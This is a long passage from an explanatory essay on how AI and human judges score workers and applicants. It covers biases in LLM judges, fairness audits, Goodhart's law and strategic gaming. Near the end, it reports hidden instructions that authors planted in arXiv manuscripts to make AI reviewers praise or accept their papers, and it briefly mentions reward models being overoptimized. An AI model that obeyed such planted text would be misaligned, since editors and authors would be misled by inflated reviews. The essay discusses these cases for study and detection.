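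*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share of changes that the firm later reverted did not rise. This counts against the worry that developers were meeting the order with broken code, although if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, the firm would still have had twice as many to find.

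A stable share of reverted changes can't show whether the changes were worth making. A developer can split one improvement into two pull requests, or fix 50 trivial faults that no user had noticed, and none of those changes would need to be reverted. The firm would need other evidence to know whether its customers had benefited.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the top of that range, a manager who scored activity would think the team had nearly tripled its output, while one who counted releases would see a 30% increase.

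One possible reason for the gap is that people still have to review and test the code and decide what to build, and AI may not have sped up this work as much. Each release may also contain more than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain. Downloads are closer to what users value, but they also depend on marketing and on whether anyone needs another program. None of the three fully measures contribution.

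The number of tokens a programmer uses is a worse proxy than any of these, because it measures input rather than output. One programmer may use a million tokens trying to get an AI system to repair a bad design, while another sees the problem and deletes the faulty part within a few hours. A dashboard of AI use would rank the first programmer above the second, though it can help a company see who may need training in the tools.

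### How well do managers judge?

It is fairer to compare software with real managers, whose ratings often differ, than with an ideal manager who notices everything. *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt, 1996) combined earlier research and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee. At that level, two supervisors would agree about which of two employees was better only about two-thirds of the time. *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000) studied nearly 4,500 managers, each rated by bosses, colleagues and subordinates. It found that more than half of the variation in the ratings came from the individual rater's habits, such as being generous or harsh.

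Some errors also favour one group over another. In *"Potential" and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue found that women at a large American retail chain received higher ratings than men for performance but lower ratings for potential. The lower potential ratings accounted for 30% to 50% of the gap in promotions. Women went on to outperform men with the same potential ratings, which suggests that managers had underestimated them.

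Simple scores sometimes improve on managers' instincts. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Workers hired with the test's help stayed longer, and the more often managers overruled its recommendations, the sooner their hires tended to leave. How long somebody stays is only a small part of what they contribute, but it is easy to check and managers were trying to predict it.

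Employers can also tell managers what ratings to give. In September 2026 a 57-year-old data analyst sued Ford, which had dismissed her after 28 years, about two years before she would have qualified for extra retirement benefits. Romero (2026), in *Ford ran a 'soft layoff' through rigged performance ratings, suit claims*, reports her allegation that Ford used performance ratings to cut staff without announcing layoffs. She claims that human resources staff told senior managers to give every salaried employee at least one "inconsistent" rating, regardless of performance, and that two such ratings in consecutive years were supposed to lead to dismissal.

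She also alleges that Ford set quotas requiring at least 30% of employees to receive the lowest ratings, allowing no more than 5% to exceed expectations on both measures, and letting nobody reach the top tier. She says group leaders could raise or lower a manager's proposed ratings as they liked. These are allegations rather than findings, but a quota like that would produce false ratings even if every manager were fair, since a manager with a team of ten would have to give three people low ratings even if all ten did their jobs well.

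An employer could run such a scheme without AI, using only a spreadsheet and a meeting, and the ratings would look like the considered opinions of people who knew the work. If the employer then used them in a layoff, it could truthfully say that humans had made every decision. An employee who wanted to challenge the result would face much the same problem as Meta's plaintiffs, because she would not have been in the meeting where the ratings were decided.

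One advantage of software over a manager is that an auditor can give it two records that differ only in whether the employee took leave, and see whether the score changes. A manager would remember the first employee when judging the second. But this test requires access to the program, which Houston's teachers did not have.

### When can an employer defend a work score?

Software is best suited to ranking workers on narrow tasks where a good result is easy to recognise. A warehouse can reasonably measure how many items a picker fetches and how many of them are wrong, since fetching the right items is most of the job. It should compare pickers who had similar goods to fetch over the same hours, and leave out time when a scanner failed or a supervisor sent someone to help elsewhere. It should also wait until it has enough data to distinguish a slow picker from an unlucky one.

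Records are complete enough when they cover the work the employer would miss if nobody did it. Narrow monitoring worked well in the 392 American restaurants studied in *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), which installed software to flag suspicious patterns in waiters' transactions. Theft fell, and weekly sales rose by about 7%, apparently because waiters put more effort into selling instead. The tills recorded nearly everything that mattered to both theft and sales. The software looked for specific kinds of fraud and did not rate how good each waiter was.

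In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined results from 94 groups of workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance on average. Monitored workers also reported slightly more stress, so an employer can't assume that collecting more data is harmless.

The consequences should also depend on how good the evidence is. A low rate over two weeks is a fair reason to ask a picker what is going wrong, but it isn't enough to dismiss her, since the cause may be badly labelled shelves. She should be able to see and correct the records behind her rate, and to explain it to someone who will listen and can change the outcome.

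Language models could make scores for office work less crude. A model that read a programmer's code and messages could detect that she had spent a week helping two new colleagues, which a keystroke count would not show. It would still miss the help she gave in person, and it would have to read a lot of private conversation to detect the rest.

Ranking workers is harder in a company-wide layoff than in any of these cases, because engineers, designers and researchers may have to compete for the same jobs. Their work can't be measured by a common rate, and a single ranking would need weights for each kind of work that can't be derived from activity logs. An employer that has to cut costs can avoid some of this problem by closing a project it no longer needs, because it then doesn't have to claim that the people on the project contributed less than anyone else.

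## What errors and biases do AI judges have, and how can an audit find them?

A language model can process far more of someone's work than a keystroke counter can, but irrelevant details can change its verdict. Researchers test for this by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the verdict changes.

### Order, length and labels

The order in which an AI judge reads two candidates can by itself decide which one it picks. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analysed a 2025 experiment by Laurito and colleagues. Five language models chose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model, and saw each pair in both orders. Across the 27 sets of choices for which Żatuchin had records of order, order alone decided 40% of the pairs in the median set. Llama 3.1 70B chose the first description 92%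 of the time in one set, while GPT-3.5 chose the second 89% of the time in another. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length can matter more than order to models that judge images and text together, some of which strongly favoured longer answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both LLM and human judges. Labels can also sway models. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) changed only a job's title to an AI-related one, and the salaries that models predicted for it rose by about 10%.

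A promotion committee can guard against order bias by running each comparison in both orders and naming a winner only if the same candidate wins both times. This doesn't correct for length bias, because swapping the order doesn't change which statement is longer.

### A taste for AI prose

In Laurito's experiment, each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges chose GPT-4's descriptions 36% of the time.

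The same bias can affect who gets a job. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and other models produce their own versions of 2,245 CVs that people had written before AI writing tools were common. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own CVs. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

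Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but a model could favour its own text only because it favours AI text in general. Żatuchin tested this by checking whether models chose their own descriptions more often than other models chose them. The difference averaged 1.9 percentage points, which was within the margin of error, and the experiment would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. The CV study found partly similar results. DeepSeek-V3 strongly preferred its own CVs to Llama's, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did not consistently prefer their own CVs to other models'. Much of the advantage in hiring may therefore go to anyone who uses a good chatbot, at the expense of people who write their own CVs.

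Xu and colleagues reduced the bias by 17% to 63% with two remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore where a CV came from. In the other, they had smaller models vote alongside it, which helps only if those models have less of the same bias.

### Names on a CV

Economists test employers for discrimination by sending them matched applications that differ only in the name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. They invented 24,024 pairs of candidates for real American job adverts. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The models answered yes or no to whether each candidate should get a phone interview.

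GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted candidates with white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names. A field experiment with large American companies had found a gap of 1.6 points. With 10,000 applicants from each group, GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap would mean that 212 fewer Black applicants than white applicants got an interview. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although the two smallest gaps could be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested.

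The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but ten of the 12 later models in this test favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had no significant gap on either test. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. This explanation fits OpenAI's models better than the rest, since GLM-5.1, another recent model, still favoured Black names by 1.6 points.

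*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) found a bias in the other direction in salary estimates. The researchers made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. All five models, most of them old, estimated salaries 1% to 3% higher for the male versions. Differences between ethnic groups were less consistent.

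The male and female CVs differed in wording as well as names, with men described by words like "decisive" and women by words like "empathetic", as they often are in real descriptions. In a follow-up with 300 CVs, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, using four models in two roles each. Masculine wording raised the salary estimate in all eight cases, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in four.

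A model could therefore pass a test on interviews and still recommend lower pay for women, so an employer has to test every kind of answer it uses. The test also has to resemble the real task. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer, and interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

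### Trading one life for another

A model that valued people differently because of their nationality would be a poor judge of what they contribute. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o did this. A model may deny such a preference if asked directly, so the researchers inferred it from many small choices.

Each question described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked in both orders and combined the answers. They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that the following formula matched the answers as closely as possible:

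P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If the two averages are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance of choosing x. If x's average is higher by the combined spread in the denominator, the chance is 84%. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model, except that the amount of noise can differ between outcomes.

The outcomes included different numbers of lives in different countries. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N lives:

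U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the number of lives in one country that have the same utility as one life in another. Suppose the utility of N lives is a ln(N) + b, where a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and so do about ten American lives, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The real estimate for GPT-4o was also roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

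It is doubtful that GPT-4o would act on such a rate. It was asked which outcome it preferred, without being told that choosing one group meant letting the other die, and it had no way to answer that the lives were equal. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and it favoured some countries over others. When they added a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" for every pair. The ranking therefore depended on forcing a choice, though GPT-4o might still not treat people equally, since a neutral option can hide a weak preference.

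A model's choices also depend on the task it is doing at the time. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. The models made some choices in reply to a bare question and others while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The overall order of 50 outcomes barely changed, but the exchange rates between outcomes varied. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. Human lives were among the outcomes whose order changed most. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, but in none when answering the bare question.

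Newer models still give orderly answers within a single format. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found that a single ranking for each subject correctly predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing, on average across seven models, but it also reports a gap between those rankings and how the models behave. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that in every model it tested, some contradictions between choices were too systematic to be noise around one ranking.

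The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* comes closer to ranking people's merit. It applies a similar method to prominent people, using models that include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One question is which of two people the model trusts more to do the right thing. The Center reports clear differences in which people the models favour. The dashboard switches off the models' extended reasoning and excludes refusals, so a ranking reflects only the answers that named a winner. The Center notes that the dashboard measures the models' preferences rather than facts about the people, but someone who sees only a screenshot may miss that.

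### Where bias enters

AI judges can learn bias from past human judgments. Suppose half the men and half the women at a firm deserve promotion. Managers have promoted 80% of the deserving men, 60% of the deserving women and nobody else. A model that learned to reproduce these decisions perfectly would promote 40% of men and 30% of women. If the firm tested the model against those past decisions, it would find no errors.

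Missing records have a similar effect, as Jonas's parental leave showed. Some people also have fuller records because someone watched them more closely. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, note that differences in re-arrest rates between Black and white defendants may partly reflect policing and unobserved crimes.

Proxies can also reflect social position. Keita and colleagues point out that a name signals education and income as well as ethnicity. Deleting the name still leaves other clues on the CV, such as an unpaid internship or membership of a sailing club. Polished prose is becoming another proxy. If a judge prefers text from a particular AI system, applicants who can afford that system gain an advantage unrelated to their work.

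### How to carry out an audit

Suppose a foundation uses an LLM judge to award fellowships for community service, and receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. An auditor should test the exact model and instructions the foundation uses, because changing either can change the results.

An auditor can begin with matched pairs, made by copying real applications and changing one attribute, such as the name. Doing this well requires many names, since any one name has associations of its own. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of two genders and four racial groups, and gives men and women in the same racial group the same surnames.

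Only the pairs with different verdicts reveal a bias. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different verdicts on 1,396 of Gao's pairs, and favoured the white name in 953 of them. If names made no difference, it would have favoured the white name in about 698, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 40. The same design can measure bias towards length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses pairs of answers that ought to tie. If a judge picks the longer answer in 50% of pairs, the shorter one in 20% and neither in the rest, its bias towards length is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

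Matched pairs can't detect missing records. Two copies of Jonas's file with different names would get the same low score.

The auditor should therefore also compare selection rates among the real applicants. If each group has 1,000 applicants and the judge accepts 500 from group A and 200 from group B, the rates are 50% and 20%. A gap that large needs an explanation, but it doesn't show whether the judge underrates group B or fewer of that group's applicants were qualified.

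A score is calibrated by group if people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. To check this, the auditor needs to know who was truly qualified. If 70% of group A applicants who scored 80 were qualified, compared with 90% of those in group B, the judge underrated group B relative to group A. For a yes-or-no decision, the closest equivalent is precision, the share of accepted applicants who are qualified.

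The auditor also calculates two error rates for each group from the same decisions. The miss rate is the share of qualified people whom the judge rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it accepts.

Finally, the auditor should run the same applications several times, changing their order and rewording the instructions. Żatuchin found that GPT-3.5 chose the first description 11% of the time in one run of a test and 49% in another run on the same day. Khan and colleagues found that models' ratings of cover letters shifted when the models had to explain their reasons, and sometimes when they compared two letters instead of rating each alone. Developers can make a model's answers less random by lowering a setting called temperature, but a judge that always gives the same answer to one prompt can still answer differently when the wording changes.

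Repeated answers from the same model are not independent evidence. When Żatuchin treated every choice as independent, the models' preference for their own text looked highly significant. It was no longer significant once he accounted for variation between pairs of models.

A consistent judge can still be wrong, as Ben's extra 20 points showed. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) notes that consistency checks without correct answers can't distinguish a biased verdict from a mistaken one. Adding more judges helps only with biases they don't share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges and people rated samples of models' behaviour. The LLM judges' ratings tended to match what the models had reported about themselves, but the human ratings did not, so agreement among the LLM judges would have been misleading.

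### Why no audit can demand everything

It seems reasonable to demand that a judge have the same precision, the same miss rate and the same false positive rate for both groups. But if one group has more qualified applicants than the other, this is impossible for any judge that makes mistakes of both kinds. Suppose 50% of applicants in group A truly qualify and 20% in group B do, and that the judge has a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 for both:

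| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Unqualified applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Qualified and accepted | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 80% | 160/200 = 80% |
| Miss rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

An unqualified applicant in group A is four times as likely to win a fellowship as one in group B. In her 2017 work on the COMPAS reoffending scores, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that explains this gap. Let p be the share of a group that qualifies, PPV the precision, FNR the miss rate and FPR the false positive rate.

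In a group of N people, pN qualify, and the judge accepts (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every qualified person it accepts, it also accepts (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, which is a quarter of a person when the precision is 0.8. Multiplying these gives the number of unqualified people it accepts. The group has (1 − p)N unqualified people in total, so dividing by that number gives the false positive rate:

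FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If both groups have the same precision and miss rate, their last two factors are equal. The false positive rates can then be equal only if p is also equal, or if the judge never accepts anyone unqualified.

The foundation could equalise the false positive rates by having the judge accept 160 unqualified people from group B instead of 40. That would raise the group's rate to 20%, but lower its precision to 50%. If the foundation instead equalised selection rates by taking 350 people from each group, at least 150 of those from group B would be unqualified, because the group has only 200 qualified applicants.

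Which measure should be equal depends on how mistakes harm people. A fellowship scheme's mistakes mainly harm the qualified people it rejects, which is a reason to equalise miss rates. If the same judge were flagging people for a fraud investigation, its mistakes would mainly harm the innocent people it flagged, so equal false positive rates would matter more.

Public opinion may not settle the choice either. Tong and colleagues asked 85 people, recruited largely through university and data science groups, to rate the fairness of imaginary systems for detecting cancer in patients of two races. What participants considered fair depended on what they believed had caused a gap in accuracy between the races. They preferred a system that was equally accurate for both when they had no reason to think the task was harder for one race, but when they learned that separate systems for each race differed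 in accuracy, they often thought it fairer to preserve the difference.

### When nobody knows the right answer

An auditor can fill in the table correctly only if they know who truly qualified. A publisher can plant misprints and count how many a proofreader misses, and a lender eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, though not whether the people it turned down would have. But no later event shows whether somebody's service to the community deserved a fellowship, so an auditor would have to ask a panel, whose members may share the judge's prejudices. In the promotion example, the model missed 20% of deserving men and 40% of deserving women, but an auditor who took the managers' decisions as correct would have reported a miss rate of zero for both.

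Even a panel without prejudices could disagree about values, as the raters did when 60 admired Nadia's whistleblowing and 40 condemned it. They agreed on the facts, so more evidence would not have produced a true label.

Such a disagreement can change the result of an audit. Suppose 30 of the 40 qualified people whom the judge rejected in group B were whistleblowers like Nadia, and the two camps agree about everyone else. By the majority's standard, the judge missed 40 of 200 qualified applicants in group B, or 20%, the same as in group A. By the minority's standard, those 30 were not qualified, so the judge missed 10 of 170, or about 6%, and the audit would show a higher miss rate for group A.

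An auditor can use matched pairs, selection rates and repeat runs without deciding what merit is. These tests can show that a judge marks people down for their names, or changes its verdict when two applications swap places. Calibration and error rates depend on a true label, so the auditor can publish them under each camp's standard. If group B had the higher miss rate under both standards, the two camps would have a shared reason to demand a correction. In this example it doesn't, so they would disagree about whether the judge was unfair to anyone.

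## How do people change their behaviour to suit a score, and how can an audit detect it?

An auditor who swaps the names on two CVs can assume that the rest of each CV stays the same. But once people know what a scorer rewards, they start changing their CVs to suit it. A scorer that passed every test in its first year can therefore give misleading scores in its second, even if nobody has altered it.

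### Four ways a measure stops working

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern with the broader version that people usually quote today, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind this effect in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

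The regressional variant doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour. Anyone who selects people by an imperfect score also selects for luck. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with merit and both follow a bell curve. If we measure each in standard deviations from the average, then

expected merit = correlation × score = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5

for someone whose score is three standard deviations above average. Only about 4% of people with that score have as much merit as it suggests, and another 4% are below average. The top scorer is still the best bet, as Garrabrant's earlier post *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out, but a committee that takes the score at face value will be disappointed. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law doesn't seem to be about this at all. That is a fair point about the name, but an auditor still needs to know how much disappointment to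 expect when nobody is gaming.

The extremal variant appears when scores reach a range where the usual relationship between score and contribution no longer holds. Among researchers who publish one to six papers a year, those who publish more may well contribute more. Someone who publishes 150 can't have done much of the work on most of them. Suppose a ministry ranks 100,000 researchers by a publication score that matches their merit exactly, except for 100 who paid to be listed as authors on other people's papers, which added ten standard deviations to their scores. If the ministry honours the top 1,000, their average merit is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If it honours only the top 100, it picks the 100 who paid, and they may be no better than researchers chosen at random.

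*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of pushing a measure too far depends on how common very large errors in the measure are. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak when doing so is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. The ministry's prize would do harm if the people who bought authorship were worse researchers than average.

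In the causal variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't increase merit. Good scientists get many invitations to speak, so a university might score its staff by the number of talks they give. If it then pays for everyone to attend more conferences, nobody has cheated, but the scores go up while the science stays the same. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example for AI scorers. Informative answers tend to be good and long, so a model that learns to score answers may reward length. Selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

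In the adversarial variant, people exploit the measure for their own ends, as citation cartels do. A firm that pays programmers for every bug they fix gives them a reason to write bugs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly a legend, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) mentions a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

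### Ten hours of a teacher's time

Honest people also respond to a score, by neglecting what it doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled this, using the debate over whether to pay teachers by their pupils' test results as an example.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours a week to divide between drilling pupils for a test and mentoring them. The school can measure what the drilling achieves but not what the mentoring does. Pupils need both, so let the value to them be the product of the two:

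value = hours of drilling × hours of mentoring

| Pay | Drilling | Mentoring | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Salary plus a small bonus for test results | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Salary plus a large bonus for test results | 12 | 0 | 0 |

A teacher on a fixed salary is content to work ten hours and doesn't mind how she spends them, so she splits them evenly between mentoring and drilling when the school asks her to. Once there is a bonus, each hour she moves from mentoring to drilling earns her more money for the same effort, so she spends all ten hours drilling. If the bonus is large, she works two extra hours, but they add nothing because she has stopped mentoring. Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that under these conditions the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the school can measure the drilling perfectly.

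Mentoring falls to zero only because the example assumes that both tasks are equally tiring and the teacher has no preference between them. A teacher who enjoyed mentoring would keep doing some of it, though the bonus would still reduce the hours spent on it. If drilling made mentoring easier, perhaps by revealing which pupils were struggling, a bonus could help with both.

The model fits some familiar pay arrangements, such as publications that pay freelance writers by the word but give staff reporters a fixed wage. It also suggests dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The school could pay a test tutor by results and a mentor by salary. That doesn't help with scoring a person's whole contribution to society, because the same person does paid work, looks after a parent and coaches the local football team, and rewarding one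 activity takes time from the others.

### Who pays to reach the pass mark?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes scoring as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people. The Contestant sees the rule and can change their record, with some effort or expense, before the Jury applies the rule. In the paper's example, a school admits children by the number of books in their home, because that number predicts success at school. Parents who know this can buy books that nobody will read and keep them in the attic.

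The Jury can anticipate the Contestant's move by raising the pass mark. Suppose a foundation offers a fellowship meant for people whose work merits 50 points or more, and winning is worth £1,250 to each applicant. A consultant can raise anyone's score for £300 a point without improving their work. If the pass mark is 50, people who merit 46 to 49 will pay up to £1,200 and win. If the foundation raises the mark to 54, someone who merits 49 gives up because passing would cost £1,500, while someone who merits 50 pays £1,200 and wins. The foundation now makes no mistakes, but people who merit 50 to 53 have to pay for polish that benefits nobody. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) has a similar example, in which raising a pass mark from 50 to 52 puts the cost on people with 50 or 51.

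*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines "social burden" as the average effort or expense that deserving people need to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any change to the original pass mark that improves accuracy by guarding against gaming also increases this burden.

The burden is also unequal when some people can game more cheaply. Suppose group A still pays £300 a point, but group B pays £600 because its members have fewer contacts who know how the system works. The ideal pass mark is 54 for group A and 52 for group B. If the foundation compromises on 53, this happens:

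| True merit | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 49 (undeserving) | Pays £1,200 and wins | Would need £2,400, so loses |
| 50 (deserving) | Pays £900 and wins | Would need £1,800, so loses |
| 51 (deserving) | Pays £600 and wins | Pays £1,200 and wins |

In the model from *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018), whenever it is harder for one group to raise its scores, the scorer's best single rule wrongly excludes some members of that group and wrongly admits some members of the other.

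Separate pass marks would solve the problem in the example, and *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) proves that well-chosen ones can reduce the disadvantaged group's burden. However, many scorers can't treat groups differently, for legal or political reasons. Subsidising group B's costs is an alternative, but Hu and colleagues found cases where a subsidy left both groups worse off because the scorer changed the rule in response.

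Milli and colleagues give an academic example of a standard that is harder for some people to meet than for others. Many American universities let new parents of either sex stop the "tenure clock", which gives them an extra year before the university decides whether to offer a permanent post. The gap between men's and women's chances of getting tenure then widened. The suggested reason is that men on leave did more research, because women did more of the childcare.

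Some people respond to a score by improving. An applicant who takes a statistics course because the score rewards it is changing her record to suit the rule, but her research may also get better. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), everyone who responds to the score chooses manipulation when real improvement costs too much. A foundation could therefore reduce gaming by paying for the course.

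### Predictions that make themselves true

A score can also change people who don't try to influence it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts.

Suppose a funder picks 100 of 200 equally good researchers at random and gives them grants, which let them publish six papers a year instead of four. A model trained on the results will predict six papers a year for those with grants and four for the rest. If the funder renews grants according to these predictions, the predictions will come true every year. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because retraining it on the data it helped to create gives the same model again.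 An auditor who compared its predictions with the results would find no errors, although the two groups differ only in their luck. The funder could discover this only by giving grants to some low scorers chosen at random.

Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Imagine a laboratory that would normally produce five papers a year, but a high prediction attracts money and staff:

output = 5 + k × (prediction − 5)

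If k is 0.5, a prediction of 9 leads to an output of 7. The funder uses that as its next prediction, and the following outputs are 6 and 5.5, so the effect of the first mistake fades. If k is 1.2, the outputs are 9.8 and then almost 10.8, and they keep rising until the money runs out. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining reaches a stable point if the population reacts mildly enough and the measure of error has certain mathematical properties. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a large class of algorithms that learn continuously from new data become stable however the population reacts. Stability does not help the hundred researchers who lost the lottery, though.

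Strategic classification is the special case of performative prediction in which the population changes because people are trying to be accepted. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) warns against treating performative prediction in general as Goodhart's law under a new name. The lottery example, for instance, involved no gaming.

### What happens to a perfectly fair ranking over time?

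In *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026) asked whether selection by merit stays fair over generations if the scorer makes no mistakes. Their model has two groups of equal size and ability. Everyone is either a "high type" or a "low type", and a college with limited places admits high types first. Admitted students become high types in the next generation with probability p. Rejected high types keep their status with a much lower probability, and rejected low types stay low.

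They proved that the two groups end up equal on average. If the college has places for 30% of the population and p is 0.9, then 27% of each group are high types in the long run. Chance still sometimes pushes the groups apart, especially if they are small, and the gaps take longer to close when the college is more effective.

The result changes if rejected members of the leading group get a small boost, for example because successful relatives help them find work. Pokharel and colleagues proved that above a certain size, this boost eventually leaves the other group with no high types at all. The threshold is

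2α(1 − p) / (1 − 2α)

where α is the share of the population that the college can admit. With the same figures as before, and if rejected high types have no other way to keep their status, the threshold is 0.06/0.4 = 0.15. A boost of 15 percentage points would therefore leave 60% of the leading group as high types and none of the other. For very small boosts their proof doesn't guarantee a gap, but their numerical results show one that persists.

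The model is far simpler than any real society, but it shows that an auditor could find every year's selection fair and still miss a growing problem, because the leading group helps its own members outside the scoring system.

### Writing for an AI judge

Authors have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers directly. In July 2025, Zhicheng Lin's *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* identified 18 manuscripts on arXiv with instructions telling a language model to praise the paper or recommend accepting it. The model could read these instructions, but a person looking at the page would not see them. The true number is probably higher, since authors could include such text in a conference submission and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

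One author defended hiding instructions to AI reviewers in papers as a trap for lazy reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin replies that an honest trap would ask for something neutral or absurd, but these instructions all favoured the author. He cites an experiment in which hidden text raised average review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. In his own test, the instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. An operator can also look for hidden text by comparing the file's text with the words visible in an image of the page.

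It is much harder to stop people from polishing their work to suit a model. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) found that authors can sway AI reviewers by rewriting the abstract, moving the discussion of related work or improving the list of contributions, all of which are normal parts of academic writing. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a study in which rewriting papers without changing their science raised their scores from AI reviewers by an average of 0.45 points. In another study, AI agents wrote papers without doing any real experiments, and language models still gave some of them favourable reviews.

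Part of the gain from rewriting may be deserved, because a clear paper is more useful than a muddled one. But a judge assessing rigour shouldn't give the same experiment a higher mark because the paper was rewritten. AI reviews also resemble one another more than human reviews do, so a style that works on one AI judge may work on many. Exaggerated claims that please one human reviewer might annoy another, so it is harder to write for all of them.

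### When the score becomes the goal

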